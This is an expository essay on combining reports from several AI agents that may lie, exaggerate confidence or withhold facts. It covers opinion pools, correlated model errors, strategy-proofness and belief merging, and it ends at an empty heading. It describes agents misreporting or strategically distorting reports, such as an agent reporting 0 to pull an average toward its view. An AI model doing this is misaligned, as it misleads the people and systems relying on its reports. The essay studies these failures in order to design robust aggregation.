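# Combining claims from several AI agents when some may lie or leave things out

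## The problem and the assumptions behind it

An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure, such as majority voting, that turns what several agents say into one view their group can act on. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied such rules for courts, expert panels and central-bank committees. Developers now need them for groups of AI agents. These agents are programs, today mostly language models with access to tools, that gather information and report on it. They may disagree, or each may cover a different part of the question, but the system as a whole has to choose one course of action. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* gives the example of a robot in space that receives information from several centres. The robot may not have time to wait for the centres to pool everything in one place, so it needs its own way to combine reports that arrive at different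 times.

Most aggregation rules assume that every agent says what it believes and leaves out nothing relevant. If an agent lies or withholds a relevant fact, the guarantees proved for those rules may no longer hold.

### Three agents and a patch

Suppose a company must decide whether to deploy a software patch, a small change to a program already in use. Three agents advise it. Agent A reports that the tests pass. Agent B knows that the tests skipped the module the patch changes. Agent C knows that a later run covered that module and passed. All three accept the rule that if the tests pass, the patch is safe. This is a default rule, meaning that it normally holds but gives way to known exceptions.

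The group should conclude from A's fact alone that the patch is safe. B's fact removes the support for that conclusion, because a test run gives no reason to trust code it didn't execute. C's fact restores the support. The group's view moves from "safe" to "unproven" and back to "safe", although nobody has made a mistake or told a lie. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* gives a similar example. A bank's bad investments point to bankruptcy, a minister's promise of state support counts against that, and the size of the bank's debts defeats the promise. Caminada represents this example as an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments with a record of which attacks which.

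If the three agents vote, each based on its own fact, A and C vote to deploy and B votes against, so the company deploys the patch. That is the right decision in this case. But the vote would also have been two to one if there had been no later run and C had only read A's test log, and the company would then have deployed an untested change. Because the votes don't include the agents' reasons, the company couldn't distinguish the two cases from the result.

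Joint deliberation is meant to fix this by having the agents exchange their reasons, revise their opinions and then act on a shared view. In *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, Bradley (2007) contrasts aggregation, which produces a group judgment but leaves individual opinions unchanged, with deliberation, which is a kind of learning from what others report. For example, suppose one person has observed that A is true and gives probability 0.3 to "A and B" and 0.7 to "A without B". Another has observed that B is true and gives 0.3 to "A and B" and 0.7 to "B without A". Any weighted average of the two leaves "A and B" at 0.3. Yet if each knows that the other's certainty comes from observation, both should raise "A and B" to probability 1 once they hear each other's report.

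Deliberation has limits. *Computing consensus* (2014) models deliberation in logic and requires that the joint view use only information already present in some agent's view, so deliberation can recombine what the agents know but cannot add a fact that none of them has. Deliberation may also end without agreement, since Bradley finds no guarantee that people who update rationally on each other's testimony will converge. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the usual form of multi-agent debate among language models. Each agent first answers alone, then the agents go through several rounds of exchange, and the group still needs an aggregation rule, such as majority voting, to settle the final answer.

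### Conclusions that a new fact can cancel

The back-and-forth over the patch is an example of non-monotonic inference, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the stock example of a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, so we infer that Tweety flies. When we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion but can keep both premises, because Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly.

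Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. Adding axioms never undoes the proof of a theorem. Everyday and expert reasoning mostly lacks this property, because it relies on what is normally true.

A new fact can cancel a conclusion in more than one way. It can support the opposite conclusion, as when learning that Tweety is a penguin gives us a reason to believe that Tweety does not fly. It can also remove the support for a conclusion. B's fact about the patch shows that the test result was no evidence about the changed module, but not that the patch is unsafe. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we see wet streets and infer rain, then recall that the city cleans the streets today and that the roofs are dry, and drop the conclusion.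 A group of agents' conclusion therefore depends on which facts have reached the group so far. If someone withholds a fact, the group may be left with a wrong conclusion, whereas in classical logic it would only be left with fewer conclusions.

### Belief, assertion and three ways to fail

An assertion is what an agent says to the group. It may differ from what the agent believes, and an aggregation rule receives only the assertion. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, keep the two apart by giving their logic separate operators for belief, intention and communication. With these they define several kinds of speech and silence. In simplified form, for an agent that addresses a hearer about a statement p:

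| Act | What the agent asserts | What it believes | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | p | p is true | nothing further required |
| Lie | p | p is false | the hearer believes p |
| Bullshit | p | neither that p is true nor that it is false | nothing further required |
| Withholding | not p | p is true | the hearer does not believe p |
| Half-truth | p, while keeping quiet that q is false | p is true and q is false | the hearer believes p and goes on to infer q |

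In the row for withholding, "not p" means that the agent does not assert p; it need not assert the opposite.

Three kinds of failure matter for the group. In an honest error, the agent believes what it asserts and is wrong, as when A misreads the test log. Misreporting is asserting something other than what one believes. It includes lies, bullshit, and misstated confidence, as when an agent is 70 percent confident in the patch but reports 95. Withholding is leaving out relevant information that one has, even if everything one says is true. Sakama and colleagues define withholding more narrowly, requiring an intention to keep the hearer from believing the fact. The broader definition is used here because the group still lacks the fact if C omits the later test run only because nobody asked about it.

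Knowing whether a statement is true is not enough to tell which failure has occurred. Under the table's definition, an agent that believes the tests failed but reports that they passed is lying, even if they did pass. A false report can be sincere. The categories also overlap. Sakama and colleagues prove that an agent that lies about p also withholds the negation of p, and that a half-truth always involves withholding. B could tell a half-truth by correctly confirming that the tests pass and saying nothing more.

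### Four assumptions

The classical results on aggregation depend, in different combinations, on four assumptions about the agents and their evidence.

- Sincerity: every agent asserts only what it believes. This excludes lies, exaggerated confidence and claims that an agent makes without any belief either way.
- Completeness: every agent asserts all the relevant information it has. This excludes silence about the skipped module or the later run, deliberate or not.
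- No stake in the result: no agent cares which view the group adopts. This excludes an agent that earns a reward for each deployed patch, and also one that merely wants its own opinion to prevail.
- Independent evidence, or known overlap: the agents' evidence comes from separate sources, or the group knows how much of it they share. This excludes counting one test log twice because two agents have read it.

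Some designers have made sincerity a rule of the system. Sakama and colleagues cite the agent language Arcol, which requires agents to make sincere contributions and lets each agent assume that the others do too. They quote a critic who concluded that agents cannot use such a language in electronic commerce or in any kind of negotiation.

A stake in the outcome can give an agent a motive to misreport, but removing the stake does not guarantee sincerity. *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) describes an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but does not want the group to accept this, because a tax would follow. Caminada compares two ways of paying a financial adviser. On commission, the adviser gains by steering clients towards particular products, and so has a reason to deceive them. Paid by the hour, the adviser no longer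 cares which product the client buys. But the client cannot judge the quality of the advice, and looking like an expert is easier than being one, so the adviser now has an incentive to bullshit rather than to deceive.

The independence assumption can fail even when every agent is honest and tells all it knows. Bradley compares two scientists who run separate experiments with two who run a single experiment together. If both report that a hypothesis is highly probable, we should be more confident in it when they ran separate experiments, because reports from a joint experiment rest on the same evidence. A weighted average of opinions does not represent this difference, although someone who knew of the overlap could adjust the weights by hand.

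Evidence suggests that language models do not make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found that this happens more often among models that are individually accurate and among models with the same developer or architecture. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three agents judged how bets on real events had turned out. Three models that are each right about 82 percent of the time should reach about 91 percent by majority vote if their errors are independent. The agents' errors had correlations between 0.529 and 0.689, and combining their answers raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

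A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions on Colombian law right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote was unweighted, and giving more weight to models with a good record might recover some of the lost accuracy.

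*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied Fermi estimation, which means roughly estimating quantities that one cannot look up. The errors of two teammates were almost uncorrelated after the mean for the item and run was subtracted. But different models' average errors on an item correlated at 0.827 over 105 pairs of models, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme items. Adding agents therefore averages out the random error but leaves most of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, but an audit flagged only 5.5 percent of the items, and removing them changed little. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no clear sign that models of the same family share more error than others. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it remains uncertain how much a group gains by mixing models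 from different developers.

### Strategy-proofness

A rule for combining beliefs is strategy-proof if no agent can get a result it prefers by misreporting its own beliefs. *On Merging Strategy-Proofness* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2004) studies this property in belief merging, which combines sets of logical statements that may conflict into one consistent set. The paper assumes that a lying agent knows the rule and the beliefs of all the others. A rule that is strategy-proof under this assumption is also safe against liars who know less, but a rule that fails may be harder to exploit in practice than the result suggests.

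Averaging fails the test because an agent can gain by misreporting what it believes. Suppose two agents report that the patch is safe with probability 0.9. A third believes the probability is 0.6 and wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to that. If it reports honestly, the average is 0.8, but if it reports 0, the average is 0.6. It has this reason to misreport even though it doesn't care about the patch itself and only wants the group to share its opinion. If the group used the median, the middle of the three reports, the result would be 0.9 whatever the third agent reported, so it would have no reason to misreport.

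A rule can be strategy-proof and still useless, for example if it returns "do not deploy" regardless of the reports. Whether a rule is strategy-proof depends on what counts as a gain and on which reports the agents can make. If the model does not include the option of staying silent about a fact, a proof of strategy-proofness does not cover withholding.

### What theorems, experiments and deployed systems can show

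A theorem covers every case that meets its premises, including groups of agents not yet built, but it cannot show that a given set of language models meets them. Dietrich and List draw a related distinction between an opportunity to manipulate, which depends only on the rule, and an incentive to manipulate, which also depends on what the agents want. A proof that a rule is manipulable shows that, for some combination of beliefs, a false report changes the result in the liar's favour. How often such combinations occur, and whether an agent would notice and use them, are empirical questions.

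Experiments can answer some of these questions. A researcher can give B the fact about the skipped module and C the fact about the later run, so she knows what each agent could have reported. She can then count the omissions, and change the payment or the aggregation rule while keeping the rest fixed. Her findings hold for the models, prompts and tasks she used. If she instructed an agent to lie, she learns how well the group copes with a liar, but not how often agents lie unprompted.

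Deployed systems face real stakes and pressures that a laboratory leaves out, and a single well-documented case can prove that a failure occurs. But observing these systems is a poor guide to how common the failure is, because the record includes only detected cases and there is rarely a comparison group that worked under a different rule. Withholding is especially hard to observe this way, because if B never mentions the skipped module, the conversation log looks the same whether B withheld the fact or never knew it.

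## Theory of honest reports: combining probabilities

An opinion pool is an aggregation rule that takes the probability each agent assigns to each possible answer and combines these into one set of probabilities for the group. Most of the theory comes from statistics, where human experts supply the probabilities. Genest and Zidek reviewed the early work in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986).

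### Three formulas

Suppose n agents consider a set of answers of which exactly one is true, such as "the patch is safe" and "the patch is unsafe". Agent i gives answer x the probability Pᵢ(x). The linear pool takes a weighted average, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x)

The geometric pool, also known as the logarithmic pool, multiplies the reports and uses the weights as exponents. The number c rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the answers sum to 1:

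P(x) = c · P₁(x)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The multiplicative pool has no weights. It multiplies the reports and divides by a power of the prior p(x), which is the probability that the agents shared before any of them saw its own evidence:

P(x) = c · P₁(x) · … · Pₙ(x) / p(x)^(n−1)

Papers use the term "multiplicative pool" differently. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) counts the geometric pool as one kind of multiplicative pool, while *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) treats the two as separate classes.

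Suppose Agent 1 reports that the patch is safe with probability 0.9 and Agent 2 reports 0.6. With equal weights and a prior of 0.5, the pools give these results:

| Pool | "Safe" before rescaling | "Unsafe" before rescaling | Group probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75 | (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Geometric | √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73 | √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.20 | 0.79 |
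| Multiplicative | 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.08 | 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.93 |

The linear and geometric results lie between the two reports, but the multiplicative result is higher than both. This follows from Bayes' rule if the two agents have separate evidence.

### Deriving the multiplicative pool

Dietrich (2009), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, starts from the idea that a group should believe what a single reasoner would believe after seeing everybody's evidence. Suppose two agents share a prior p. Agent 1 has evidence E₁ and reports P₁(x) = p(x | E₁), and Agent 2 has evidence E₂ and reports P₂(x) = p(x | E₂). The derivation has four steps.

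1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x given both pieces of evidence is proportional to p(x) · p(E₁ and E₂ | x).
2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which answer is true, this equals p(x) · p(E₁ | x) · p(E₂ | x).
3. The group hasn't seen E₁, but it can work back from the report. Bayes' rule gives p(E₁ | x) = P₁(x) · p(E₁) / p(x), and likewise for E₂.
4. Substituting both expressions gives P₁(x) · P₂(x) / p(x), multiplied by p(E₁) · p(E₂). That last product is the same for every answer, so it disappears in the rescaling.

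The agents never have to describe their evidence. Dietrich values this because evidence can be hard to put into words, as when one juror notices something suspicious in a defendant's smile.

The result is easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability that an answer is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Agent 1's evidence alone moved the odds to 9 to 1, and Agent 2's alone moved them to 1.5 to 1, so both pieces of evidence favour the patch. Together they multiply the odds by 13.5, which gives a probability of 0.93. The geometric pool takes the square root of 13.5, as if each agent had only half its evidence. In both averaging pools, Agent 2's report lowers the group's probability below 0.9, even though Agent 2 found further evidence that the patch is safe.

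The multiplicative pool's result depends heavily on the prior. For the same two reports, it gives 0.98 with a prior of 0.2, 0.82 with a prior of 0.75, and 0.6 with a prior of 0.9. In the last case, Agent 1 has learned nothing, so only Agent 2's evidence counts. A higher prior lowers the group's probability because each agent needed less supporting evidence to reach the same report.

If the agents start from different priors, each has to report both its prior pᵢ and its current opinion Pᵢ. Dietrich's general formula multiplies the group's prior by the ratio Pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x) for every agent. If Agent 2 went from 0.75 to 0.6, its evidence halved the odds, so its report should count against the patch even though 0.6 is above one half. The group also needs its own prior, and Dietrich suggests a geometric pool of the agents' priors, since those all rest on the same shared information.

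### Counting the same evidence twice

The second step of the derivation fails if the agents saw the same evidence. Suppose two agents start at 0.5, read one test log and both arrive at 0.9. The group has only one log, so its probability should be 0.9, which the linear and geometric pools return. The multiplicative pool counts the log twice and returns 0.988. The error grows with the size of the group. If ten agents read one weakly encouraging log and each reports 0.6, the multiplicative pool returns 0.98.

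Partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose Agents 1 and 2 both read a log that by itself would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. Agent 1 also has favourable evidence of its own and ends at 0.9, while Agent 2 has unfavourable evidence of its own and ends at 0.6. The correct group probability is 0.82, but a multiplicative pool with a prior of 0.5 gives 0.93. With two agents, a simple fix is to include everything they both know in the prior, which here means setting it to 0.75 and gives the correct 0.82.

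With three or more agents, several may share evidence that the others lack, and no single prior corrects for this. In Dietrich's example of a jury, juror 1 heard the first witness, juror 2 heard the second and juror 3 heard both. His method multiplies the three jurors' opinions and, in this case, divides by two other opinions: the one that the first witness's report would justify when added to what all three jurors know, and the corresponding one for the second witness. To supply these, jurors 1 and 3 would have to work out together what evidence they share, and so would jurors 2 and 3. Each pair could instead simply tell the remaining juror what their shared witness said before anyone reports a probability.

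Evidence can be correlated even when no two agents have made the same observation. Dietrich and List point out that the combined strength of two correlated pieces of evidence is not the product of their separate strengths. Language models often make the same mistakes, as the studies of bet resolution and Fermi estimation found, so a multiplicative pool of their reports is likely to be overconfident unless someone corrects for the correlation.

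### Which pool meets which axioms

Another way to choose a pool is to state general requirements, or axioms, and ask which formulas satisfy them. Dietrich and List discuss four axioms that distinguish the three pools. The table omits the trivial pools that give one agent all the weight.

| Axiom | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: if all agents report the same probabilities, the group adopts them | Yes | Yes | No |
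| Event-wise independence: the group's probability for an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity: pooling and then updating on shared news gives the same result as updating and then pooling | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity: news has the same effect whether one agent learns it before pooling or the group learns it afterwards | No | No | Yes |

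Dietrich and List argue that unanimity is compelling only when the agents have the same information. If several experts each start with a low probability and reach 0.9 on separate evidence, the group knows more than any of them and should assign a probability above 0.9.

Dietrich and List cite a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that with more than two possible answers, only linear pools satisfy both event-wise independence and unanimity. The geometric pool, for example, violates event-wise independence. Suppose the answers are "safe", "minor fault" and "serious fault". One agent gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric pool gives "safe" about 0.56, although both agents said 0.5. If the question had been only "safe or not", it would have given 0.5. With a linear pool, an event's probability doesn't depend on how the alternatives are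 divided, so the group can settle one event at a time.

A linear pool must, however, keep each agent's weight the same for every event. Suppose the group took its probability of "safe" from Agent 1, who says 0.9, and its probability of "unsafe" from Agent 2, who says 0.4. The two would sum to 1.3 instead of 1. So the group cannot simply give each agent more weight on events within its specialty.

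The source of the weights is also unclear. Genest and Zidek wrote that "no definite indications can be given concerning the choice or interpretation of the weights". One proposal, which Bradley attributes to DeGroot and to Lehrer and Wagner, derives them from the agents' respect for one another. Each agent replaces its opinion with an average of everyone's, weighted by its respect for each agent, including itself, and the group repeats this until the opinions converge. If Agent 1 gives itself 0.8 and Agent 2 0.2, while Agent 2 gives Agent 1 0.4 and itself 0.6, reports of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.84 and 0.72 after one round and settle at 0.8. Bradley finds the method unsatisfactory as an account of rational belief revision. Repeated averaging also keeps the result between the original reports, so it cannot reach the 0.93 that separate evidence would justify.

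A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if, when everyone receives the same new evidence, it gives the same result whether the agents update before pooling or the group updates afterwards. Suppose a public bug report is three times as probable if the patch is unsafe as if it is safe. Starting again from reports of 0.9 and 0.6, the linear pool gives 0.50 if the group pools first and 0.54 if the agents update first. The geometric pool gives 0.55 either way. The multiplicative pool gives 0.82 if the group pools first and 0.60 if the agents update first, because both updated reports then include the bug report and the pool counts it twice. Updating the prior as well removes the discrepancy.

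*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under regularity conditions, only the geometric pool satisfies external Bayesianity. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) then described all the pools that satisfy it, including some whose weights vary with the reports. Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions that single out the geometric pool as technical and not compelling in themselves, so the axioms make a weaker case for this pool than for the other two. They prove that individualwise Bayesianity alone singles out the multiplicative pool.

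Linear, geometric and multiplicative pools can all make two events dependent even when every agent believes they are independent. Suppose two agents believe that faults in two modules are independent, but one gives each fault probability 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. A linear pool with equal weights gives each fault 0.5 and both together 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.25. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should always preserve independence, since agents may agree on it by accident and not because they understand the causes.

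They conclude that the linear pool suits a group that wants to represent its members fairly, the geometric pool suits a group whose members interpret the same information differently, and the multiplicative pool suits a group whose members have separate information. They think fairness is the only justification for linear pooling. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, offer a partial exception, in which a decision maker treats the experts' reports as data but can specify only the average report to expect. Given a consistency condition, Bayes' theorem leads to a linear formula that includes the decision maker's own prior. If the experts are independent given the truth, it leads to a product formula instead. So averaging can be a reasonable response to knowing very little about how the reports arise.

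### What a single probability leaves out

Agents can report the same probabilities from very different amounts of evidence. Suppose Agents 1 and 2 watch separate runs of the patched program, and each reports the share of successes it saw as its probability that the next run will succeed. If Agent 1 saw 9 successes in 10 runs and Agent 2 saw 60 in 100, they report 0.9 and 0.6, and their combined record is 69 out of 110, or 0.63. If Agent 1 saw 90 in 100 and Agent 2 saw 6 in 10, the reports are the same, but the combined record is 96 out of 110, or 0.87. No pool that receives only the two probabilities can be right in both cases. An average weighted by the number of runs would be right in both, but the agents would have to report those numbers too.

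The loss can be greater when one fact changes what another means, as when agent B knows that the tests behind agent A's result skipped a module. Suppose half of all patches are safe and the tests skip the module one time in nine, regardless of whether the patch is safe. The tests always pass if they skip the module, and otherwise pass exactly when the patch is safe. A, who knows only that the tests passed, should report 0.9. B, who knows only that they skipped the module, should report 0.5. The multiplicative pool returns 0.9, but the probability given both facts is only 0.5. If B had instead known that the tests covered the module, it would still have reported 0.5, but the two facts together would have made it certain that the patch is safe.

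Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe an extreme case. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. Whatever each agent sees, its probability that the types match is 0.5. The group therefore learns nothing if the agents report only their probabilities, but it would know whether the types match if they reported what they saw.

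Chu and Shen measure the damage with logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. The damage is the lowest average loss achievable from the agents' exact probabilities minus the lowest achievable from all their evidence. With natural logarithms, this difference is log 2, or about 0.69, in the connector case, which is all the uncertainty there was. In the patch example it is about 0.10. The difference is zero if the agents' private observations are independent given the true answer and the information they share, which is also the condition under which the multiplicative pool is correct. Chu and Shen also tested the effect of the message format with language models.

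### What the results need from the reporters

All three pools rely on agents reporting what they believe, but an exaggerated report does more damage in a multiplicative pool than in an average. If one of two agents believes 0.7 but reports 0.95, the exaggeration raises the group's probability by 0.125 in a linear pool with equal weights, while in the multiplicative pool it makes the group's odds about eight times too high.

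The multiplicative pool also works only if that probability is the correct conclusion from the agent's evidence, because the group works backwards from the report to the strength of the evidence. An honest agent that reasons badly therefore misleads the group just as one that exaggerates does. Each agent has to include all its relevant evidence in its calculation, report its prior if the group doesn't share one, and say which observations it has in common with others. When facts bear on one another, as A's and B's do, the agents have to report the facts themselves.

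If one agent gives "safe" a probability of 0, the multiplicative pool returns 0 whatever probabilities below 1 the other agents report, and so does the geometric pool if that agent has some weight. If another agent reports 1, neither pool gives an answer. Dietrich and List therefore define both pools only for reports that give every possible answer a probability above 0. An agent should report 0 or 1 only if no evidence from anyone else could change its mind.

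## Theory of honest reports: merging conflicting statements

Agents often report true-or-false statements, such as "the tests passed", instead of probabilities. The simplest way to combine these reports is a majority vote on each statement. But the winning statements can contradict one another, even if each agent's own statements are consistent.

### Why voting on each statement fails

Write p for "the tests passed" and q for "the tests covered the changed module". Suppose the company will deploy the patch only if both are true, and three agents give these opinions:

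| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q", a problem known as the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox. The company deploys the patch if it takes votes on p and q separately and draws the conclusion itself, but not if it takes a vote on the conclusion.

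Requiring larger majorities doesn't solve the problem. If five agents each doubt a different one of five conditions, every condition wins by four votes to one, although no agent believes that all five hold.

The contradiction arises because the group settles each statement separately. Belief merging instead starts from each agent's whole belief base, the statements it puts forward as its beliefs, and looks for one consistent view.

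### Pooling the worlds that agents consider possible

Logicians describe a belief by the worlds it leaves open, where a world makes every basic statement true or false. If the only basic statements are p and q, the four worlds are 11, 10, 01 and 00. The first digit stands for p, the second for q, and 1 means true. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

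A group's distributed belief is what follows from its members' combined beliefs. To find it, we take the intersection of the members' sets of possible worlds, which keeps only the worlds that every member considers possible. Suppose Agent 1 believes p and so allows 11 and 10, while Agent 2 believes "if p, then q" and allows 11, 01 and 00. Only 11 is in both sets, so the group believes q, although neither agent believed it alone.

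The method fails when the agents conflict. If Agent 1 believes p and Agent 2 believes that p is false, no world is in both sets. The group believes whatever is true in all the remaining worlds, so when none remain, it believes every statement, including both p and its negation. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* (Liau) points out that such a result is useless for further reasoning. This could not happen if all the agents' beliefs were true, because the real world would then be in every set, but even honest agents make mistakes.

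Conflict also matters when agents pass their beliefs along a network and influence one another. AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents* (2026) explains that if the initial beliefs are compatible, the only consensus the network can reach is all of them combined, but if they conflict, the outcome is harder to predict.

*Cautious Distributed Belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2022) avoids the collapse by looking at subgroups. A subgroup is consistent if its members have at least one possible world in common, and maximal if adding any other member of the group would leave them with no world in common. The group cautiously believes a statement if every maximal consistent subgroup has distributed belief in it.

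In one example, Agent a believes that p is true and q is false, while Agent b believes q and has no opinion on p. They cannot both be right about q, so each forms a separate subgroup. The subgroups agree on neither statement, so the group believes neither. Then Agent c joins, who believes p and has no opinion on q. Agents b and c are compatible, so they can combine their information and believe both statements. The group now believes p, but still not q, because a rejects it.

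Cautious belief becomes contradictory only if every member's own beliefs are contradictory. But adding a member can remove a group belief, which never happens with standard distributed belief. In the example, b alone believes q, but b and a together do not.

The number of agents on each side makes no difference. Suppose nine agents believe both q and r, and a tenth believes only that q is false. The maximal consistent subgroups are the nine together and the tenth alone. Since the tenth has no opinion on r, the group loses its belief in r as well as in q, although no agent disputes r. One honest agent that misread a log could have this effect. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) defines group belief for planning programs by removing the conflicting beliefs, which would let the group keep r.

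A more permissive version requires only that some maximal consistent subgroup believes the statement. *Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) calls this bold distributed belief. The group of ten would boldly believe q, because the nine do, and also boldly believe that q is false, because the tenth does. It would never boldly believe "q and not q", since no consistent subgroup does. A group that acts on bold beliefs therefore cannot safely combine its conclusions, and a group that votes on each statement has the same problem.

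### Strength of belief and of disagreement

Neither version accounts for how firmly the agents hold their beliefs. Lorini and Rozplokhas (November 2025) proposed a logic in which each agent gives every statement in its base a whole-number weight, and the group's weight for a statement is the sum of its members' weights. The group believes a conclusion with strength k if the conclusion still follows after any statements with a total weight of up to k are removed. The strength of a disagreement is the smallest total weight that the group must remove to make its combined base consistent.

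Lorini and Rozplokhas give the example of a committee that decides which research projects to list as fundable. All four members accept that a project belongs on the list exactly when its idea is innovative and its team is of high standard. Ann believes the idea is innovative and Cath believes it is not. Bob believes the team is of high standard and John believes it is not.

Suppose each member gives the shared rule a weight of 5, Ann gives her claim 3, Bob gives his 2, and Cath and John give theirs 1 each. Dropping Cath's and John's claims restores consistency while removing the least total weight, which is 2, so the disagreement has strength 2. The remaining statements imply that the project belongs on the list. The group believes this conclusion with strength 2 and its negation with strength 1. The combined base is still contradictory, but the group can use the weights to tell which conclusion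 has more support.

The sums treat the agents as independent and equally important. A statement that two agents took from the same log counts twice, as it does in a multiplicative pool.

### Merging by distance

Another approach is to find the worlds closest to what all the agents reported. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) describes this four-step method.

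1. List the worlds that satisfy the integrity constraints, which are statements the result must respect, such as physical laws.
2. Measure how far each world is from each agent's base. The usual measure between two worlds is the Hamming distance, the number of basic statements on which they differ. The distance from a world to a base is the distance to the nearest world that the base allows.
3. Combine each world's distances to all the bases into one number, for example by adding them.
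4. Keep the permitted worlds with the lowest number. The group accepts whatever is true in all of them.

Everaere and colleagues illustrate this with three friends planning a holiday. The inputs are goals, but the method works the same way for beliefs. The three digits of a world stand for a long holiday, the seaside and the mountains, so 110 means a long holiday at the seaside and 000 means a short holiday at home. Marie would accept 000, 001 or 111, Alain 001 or 110, and Pierre 000 or 110. There are no constraints.

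Take the world 000. It is one of Marie's options, so its distance to her base is 0. Alain doesn't accept it, but it differs from his option 001 only in the last digit, so the distance is 1. Pierre accepts it, which gives 0, and the total is 1. The same calculation for all eight worlds gives these distances, with the closest worlds first:

| World | Marie | Alain | Pierre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
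| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The merged worlds are 000, 001 and 110. In the first two, the friends take a short holiday, at home or in the mountains, and in the third they take a long one at the seaside. No world satisfies all three friends, but each of these satisfies two of them and is one change away from satisfying the third. The merged view leaves the choice among these worlds open, but in all of them the friends go to the seaside exactly when the holiday is long. This result assumes that the friends state their real goals. Everaere and colleagues also use the example to study what happens if Marie lies.

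A different aggregation function can change the result. If the friends used the largest distance instead of the sum, six of the eight worlds would tie at 1. A finer rule, called leximax, compares the largest distances first, then the second largest, and so on. Here it selects the same three worlds as the sum.

*Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) gives an example in which the sum and leximax produce different results. Four co-owners of a block of flats must decide whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more of these will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, which the rent constraint rules out.

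The sum selects building everything and raising the rent, which is the opposite of what the third owner wanted on all four points. Leximax selects building either the tennis court or the car park alone, with no rent increase, so nobody is more than two changes from an acceptable outcome.

This kind of compromise can make sense for goals but go badly wrong for beliefs. Suppose Agent 1 reports that the tests passed and covered the module (11), while Agent 2 reports that they failed and skipped it (00). The worlds 10 and 01 are at distance 1 from both agents, whereas 11 and 00 are each at distance 0 from one agent and 2 from the other. Leximax therefore selects 10 and 01, which both agents ruled out. If we sum the distances instead, all four worlds tie, so the group learns nothing.

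Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare this problem to doctors proposing different treatments for a patient, where it is better to choose one treatment than to mix them. They describe rules that select only worlds that at least one agent considers possible, as long as the constraints allow any such world. One of these rules, leximin, compares the smallest distances first. In the example, it selects 11 and 00, so it keeps the agents' only point of agreement, that p and q have the same truth value.

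Distance-based merging always gives a consistent view, but the result can depend on which statements count as basic. For the three agents in the vote on p and q, the worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 have distance sums of 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the group accepts both p and q and deploys the patch. If we add a third basic statement, "the patch is ready", with the constraint that it is true exactly when p and q both are, the four permitted worlds, 111, 100, 010 and 000, have sums of 4, 4, 4 and 5. Three worlds now tie, and the group can no longer tell whether the patch is ready, although no agent has changed its opinion.

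### Merging by selecting statements

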